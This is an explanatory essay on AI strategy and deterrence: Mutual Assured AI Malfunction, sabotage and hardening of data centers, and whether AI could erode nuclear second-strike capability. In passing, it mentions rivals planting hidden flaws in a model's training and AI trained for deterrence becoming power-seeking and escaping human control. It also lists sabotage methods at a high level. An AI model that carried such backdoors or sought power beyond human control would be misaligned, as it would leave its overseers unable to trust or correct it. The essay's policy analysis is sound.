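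## Where states are still the adversaries: data centers, sabotage and retaliation

The argument that nuclear defenses encourage attack needs few changes where AI protection affects how states threaten each other. Unlike a hospital's backup generators, a bunker around the data center that trains a country's most advanced AI might help that country overpower a rival, because the rival could no longer count on being able to wreck the training. The bunker can therefore remove the threat that was holding the country back.

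### Deterrence by sabotage

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. If one state came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, other states would threaten to sabotage the project, and this threat would discourage bids for dominance. They called the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja defended it later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

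A promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not remove the danger. Russia, for example, would take little comfort from American assurances, according to the same AI Frontiers essay.

Unlike nuclear retaliation, which would destroy cities, sabotage would mainly destroy the project, so MAIM is closer to deterrence by denial than to deterrence by punishment. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the forms sabotage could take, starting with the mildest. A state could hack a training run, pay criminals to cut a data center's cables, assassinate leading researchers, or fire conventional missiles at data centers and power stations. At the extreme, it could use nuclear weapons, including one exploded high in the atmosphere to disable electronics across a continent.

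Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the argument for MAIM into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three hold is therefore about 25 percent. These are one researcher's judgments, but they show that MAIM could fail even if each step is more likely than not.

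### Why a protected data center weakens the threat

Tan's condition for a nuclear first strike also fits a bid for superintelligence. Let π be the chance that the project survives sabotage, V the value of dominance, I the cost of the project and D the loss if a rival wrecks it, including any fighting that follows. If holding back is worth zero and a project that survives always succeeds, the bid is worthwhile when

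V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose the project costs 2, a successful attack on it would do damage of 10, and the project has a 20 percent chance of surviving. The state would go ahead only if it valued dominance at more than 50. If hardening raises the chance of survival to 60 percent, that threshold falls to 10, or to 15 if the hardening costs 3. A state that valued dominance at 30 would therefore go ahead only if it could harden the project.

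Missile defense lowers D, the damage from retaliation. Hardening a data center raises π, the chance that the bid works, which lowers the threshold even if a failed bid would do the bidder as much harm as before. Delaney estimates that hardening would make the United States less likely to back down. If hardening cut the chance of backing down from 60 to 30 percent, the overall chance that MAIM slows AI would fall from 25 to 13 percent.

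The rival may sabotage the project before the builders finish. Suppose it sees a 40 percent chance that the project will lead to dominance, which would be a loss of 100 for the rival, and expects to know for certain within a year. Sabotage carries an expected loss of 25, mostly because it might start a war, and works 80 percent of the time. The rival can try it only once.

| | Expected cost of attacking now | Expected cost of waiting a year |
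|---|---|---|
| The data center stays exposed | 33 | 18 |
| Hardening will cut the chance of successful sabotage to 20 percent | 33 | 40 |

If the data center stays exposed, the rival does better to wait, because it will probably learn that it doesn't need to attack. If hardening is under way, an attack next year would be too unlikely to work to be worthwhile. The rival must then either attack now or accept a 40 percent chance of losing 100. Attacking now has the lower expected loss, so the rival sabotages the project even though it thinks the project will probably fail.

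This depends on the rival losing fairly little from sabotage. If a threat of severe retaliation raised that loss to 40, the rival's total loss from attacking now would be 48, and it would leave the project alone. The data center would then be finished safely, but MAIM would no longer provide the restraint it was supposed to.

Hardening can also stop the milder kinds of sabotage first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect security at advanced AI projects to improve, partly because they could use AI to find and fix their own flaws. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, a rival would have only missiles left. A state might then fire on a data center because it wrongly believed its enemy was training a dangerous system there. Protection that stops hackers but not missiles could therefore make war more likely, even if it makes sabotage rarer.

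The original proposal recommends measures that leave AI projects open to attack. Under it, states would agree on which kinds of AI development might lead to which kinds of sabotage, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. Distance from a city protects the people who live there without making the data center harder to hit. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat missile strikes as a last resort, after covert sabotage and open cyberattacks.

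Delaney's advice about hardening data centers depends on whether one prefers MAIM or an American race for superintelligence. People who prefer the race should harden data centers early and learn to spread training across many sites. Those who prefer MAIM should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, which could keep out even the best-equipped governments, so that rivals can see what a project is doing and disrupt it without missiles. But security that a rival's spies can get past may also let in criminals who want to steal a model.

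Even a very secure building might not be enough. Delaney notes that a rival could plant hidden flaws in a model's training, or merely claim to have done so. The military might then distrust its own AI and refuse to use it for anything important. Building strong protection also takes time and money, which could let the rival catch up.

### Red lines and secret progress

A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that this clarity helps nuclear deterrence work, because each side knows what would justify retaliation. AI development has no such obvious trigger, since a state could add computing power gradually and no single addition would seem worth a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also holds that successful deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and finds that MAIM in its present form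 does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja focus on the point at which AI goes from assisting people with AI research to doing it fully autonomously. This threshold is clearer than a limit on "dangerous" AI, but the change could still be gradual, as Delaney points out. A company might keep a few people in the process for appearance's sake.

Delaney offers two replies to the objection. The first is that a vague line can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. The second is that a state could show where its line is by starting with small cyberattacks and leaving time to negotiate before doing anything worse. The second reply works only if small attacks are still possible, which is another reason why security that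 stops all but the most violent attacks could be dangerous.

Even a clear line is of little use if nobody can tell when a rival crosses it. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, the defense analyst Iskander Rehman recalls that Britain and the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test by using filters on aircraft to collect radioactive particles from the air. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the result. A program that became superintelligent would probably give no comparable sign. The low-cost models of the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American observers even though the company published them.

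Supporters of MAIM can answer that governments are good at spying on companies. Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely, and thinks progress over months or years would give China time to react. But he notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so Chinese spies could report accurately on an American project and still fail to persuade their leaders that it mattered.

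The nuclear comparison is also incomplete because private companies do most of the work on American AI. Rehman suggests that the United States may have to declare some AI companies off limits, or state that its nuclear weapons protect certain computing facilities in wartime. Such a promise could protect a data center that has no physical defenses. It would affect MAIM in much the same way as the threat of retaliation in the earlier example, by making sabotage riskier for the attacker. But if a rival didn't believe the promise and attacked anyway, the promise could turn the sabotage into a nuclear crisis.

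### Escalation, misalignment and time

Whether MAIM would make war more likely depends on what would happen without it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a state trying to enforce it could start a nuclear war, especially if somebody in the chain of command misunderstood the rules. But they argue that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say which risk is greater. Delaney considers a third outcome, in which the United States and China agree to slow down together. China might be more willing to accept limits on its own AI if it was frightened enough to sabotage America's.

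Sabotage might also affect how states train their AI. Under long-term deterrence, each government would want systems that could watch its rivals, resist them and strike back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum relay the concern that training AI for these tasks could make it more inclined to seek power, and so more likely to escape human control. They add that governments would probably train AI to favor their own side even without such deterrence. Slower development would also give researchers more time to learn to align AI. They leave open the overall effect on misalignment.

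Large data centers are good targets for sabotage because advanced training now needs a great deal of computing power in a few places. As chips and training methods improve, a state could do the same work with less equipment spread across more sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect sabotage only to delay progress. Hardening data centers would shorten the delay, but the delay would eventually end even if they were all left exposed.

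### AI and nuclear retaliation

AI could also weaken the threat of nuclear retaliation. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani described three ways a country could take away its enemy's second strike. It could find and destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons, disable the systems that carry the order to launch, or stop the missiles in flight.

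These methods can work together. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, considers a first strike backed by a missile defense that stops the missiles that survive it. A cyberattack could also delay retaliation for a few minutes or hours while the attacker hunts for more launchers.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a country with a large lead in AI could do all this by making weapons and sensors much cheaper. Radar satellites could look for the faint wake of a moving submarine. Other satellites could use lasers to find submarines down to about 200 meters in clear weather, and underwater drones could follow them. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and so make leaders less reluctant to order one. Tens of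 thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down the missiles that survived the strike.

Much of Pimpale's argument rests on the cost of missiles compared with interceptors. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the country building missiles can always afford to stay ahead. He says that AI could lower the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, then considers an interceptor that costs $100,000. But a tenfold reduction would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold reduction.

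Even a tenfold cost reduction would be difficult. Pimpale reports that two American rocket companies spend between 31 and 51 percent of their budgets on producing and launching rockets, and the rest on research and administration. If AI made the research and administration free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold reduction, production and launch costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that AI could lower these too, since they include a lot of engineering work and expensive parts whose price mostly reflects research and testing. But the costs of welding, assembly and materials would remain, and his forecast doesn't assume any progress in robotics.

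### The physical limits

Winter-Levy thinks submarines would be especially hard to eliminate. They move quietly through tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Nuclear-powered submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine weak signals from many sensors to find them, but the country that owns the submarines could create false targets by playing recordings of submarines underwater, or sabotage the sensors nearest its coast.

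An attacker also has to find every submarine at once. Suppose a rival has ten at sea, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding each. If the chances are independent, it will find all ten only about 60 percent of the time. To be 99 percent sure of finding them all, it would need about a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If one carrying 200 escaped and a missile defense stopped 90 percent of them, 20 would still get through.

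Missiles on trucks are easier to find, partly because anyone can study photographs of the launchers China shows in parades. AI could search satellite images for them much faster than people can. But Lalwani notes that the defender could hide real trucks under netting, build fake ones, or move them at night and under cloud. These methods are cheap and don't require advanced AI, so a country could fall far behind in AI and still protect some of its weapons.

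Destroying the enemy's command system might not prevent retaliation either. Some bunkers are about 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, Russia built a system meant to retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

A better missile defense would face decoys that look like warheads and cost less than interceptors. An enemy could mislead the AI that tells decoys from warheads by changing how its missiles behave in tests it expects others to watch. The enemy could also avoid missiles and use a nuclear torpedo or smuggle in a bomb.

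No country could rehearse the whole attack against real targets. A president would have to trust an AI system's claim that it had found every weapon, knowing that one mistake could lead to the loss of several cities. These obstacles make a perfect first strike unlikely, but Winter-Levy acknowledges a long-running disagreement about whether it has to be perfect. Most academics who study the question think even a few surviving weapons would be enough to deter an attack. American policymakers have long put more value on limiting the damage, because they see losing two cities as very different from losing twenty.

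Civil protection matters most if leaders weigh how many cities they would lose. Shelters that saved half of a city's population might influence a leader who was already comparing two lost cities with twenty, but they would not make retaliation acceptable to one who considered the loss of any city unthinkable. A discussion under *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* raises the possibility that if AI and robots ran the economy and a country's leaders were safe from attack, those leaders might have less reason to protect everyone else. A bunker for a few decision-makers could then encourage leaders to take more risks than shelters for the whole population would, while saving far fewer people.

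### When a rival can see the danger coming

The danger of an attack also depends on whether AI improves faster than rivals can respond. Rivals would notice thousands of new interceptors or underwater sensors, but better software for analyzing existing satellite images could appear suddenly and remain secret. Winter-Levy therefore thinks better military intelligence could briefly make a first strike seem possible before the other side knew it was in danger.

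The United States has been through similar periods before without using its advantage to attack. It had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, and for part of the Cold War its navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to be sure of destroying them all. Winter-Levy attributes American restraint during the nuclear monopoly partly to moral and political objections, which are left out of an inequality that compares an attacker's losses and gains.

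Rivals can't rely on that restraint, so the belief that AI might eventually make a first strike possible could be dangerous long before it became true. A country that feared losing its ability to retaliate might build more missiles or prepare to launch them at the first warning. It might also drive its mobile missiles faster to avoid detection, or let junior officers order a launch. Schelling thought weapons that could survive an attack were stabilizing, but some of these precautions would make accidents more likely.

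Pimpale adds that a country falling behind might attack its rival's AI directly by interfering with chip supplies or sabotaging training. It would have to act before the rival had trained the systems that gave it the advantage. A country that feared for its nuclear weapons could therefore have a reason to carry out the sabotage that MAIM relies on. A country that built a missile defense and hardened its data centers at the same time would give its rival two reasons to act before either was finished.

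### What the protection shields

A useful test for any protective measure is whether it shields bystanders or shields a dangerous project or a state's power to attack. Bystanders here are people whose exposure to harm doesn't restrain anyone. Civilians behind a missile defense don't qualify, because their exposure restrains their own government.

A hardened data center fails the test if it is used to train a system that other states would sabotage out of fear. Hardening it weakens the threat of sabotage, which may be restraining the project. A state might still want the protection, for example to stop terrorists from stealing the model, but it should expect rivals to respond as they would to a weapon.

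National missile defense also fails the test if it is good enough to reduce retaliation after a first strike. A small system that could stop one missile launched by mistake, but not the warheads from a single surviving submarine, comes much closer to passing.

Patching hospital software protects bystanders. No government refrains from building superintelligence because its hospitals are easy to hack, and patching them doesn't make a rival's nuclear weapons any less destructive. Patching might embolden a state only if it plans cyberattacks and fears the same in return, and even then hospitals are only a small part of what an enemy could hack.

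*Vaccine capacity* passes easily if it can make vaccines against many diseases and supply other countries. It helps against natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and AI-assisted terrorism. But if a state secretly made a biological weapon and vaccinated only its own population, the same factories would support an attack. Sharing vaccines and letting foreign inspectors into the factories would make that use harder without reducing protection against an ordinary epidemic.

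Some measures protect both civilian services and AI projects. A stronger power grid keeps hospitals running and may also keep an AI project running during an attack. Stronger security at a cloud computing company protects medical records as well as any advanced models trained on the same machines. Governments can sometimes separate the two by putting generators at hospitals first and requiring large AI data centers to use their own power supply, so that a rival who sabotaged a data center would not also cut power to patients.

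Protection against the theft of AI models is harder to separate from protection against rival states. The security that keeps a criminal from copying a model may also keep a rival government from finding out what the model can do or interfering with its training. Inspectors could provide some of the information that spies would have gathered, and an agreement to slow down development could provide some of the restraint that sabotage would have imposed. Without inspections or an agreement, security that makes theft less likely also makes it easier for a state to seek dominance in secret.
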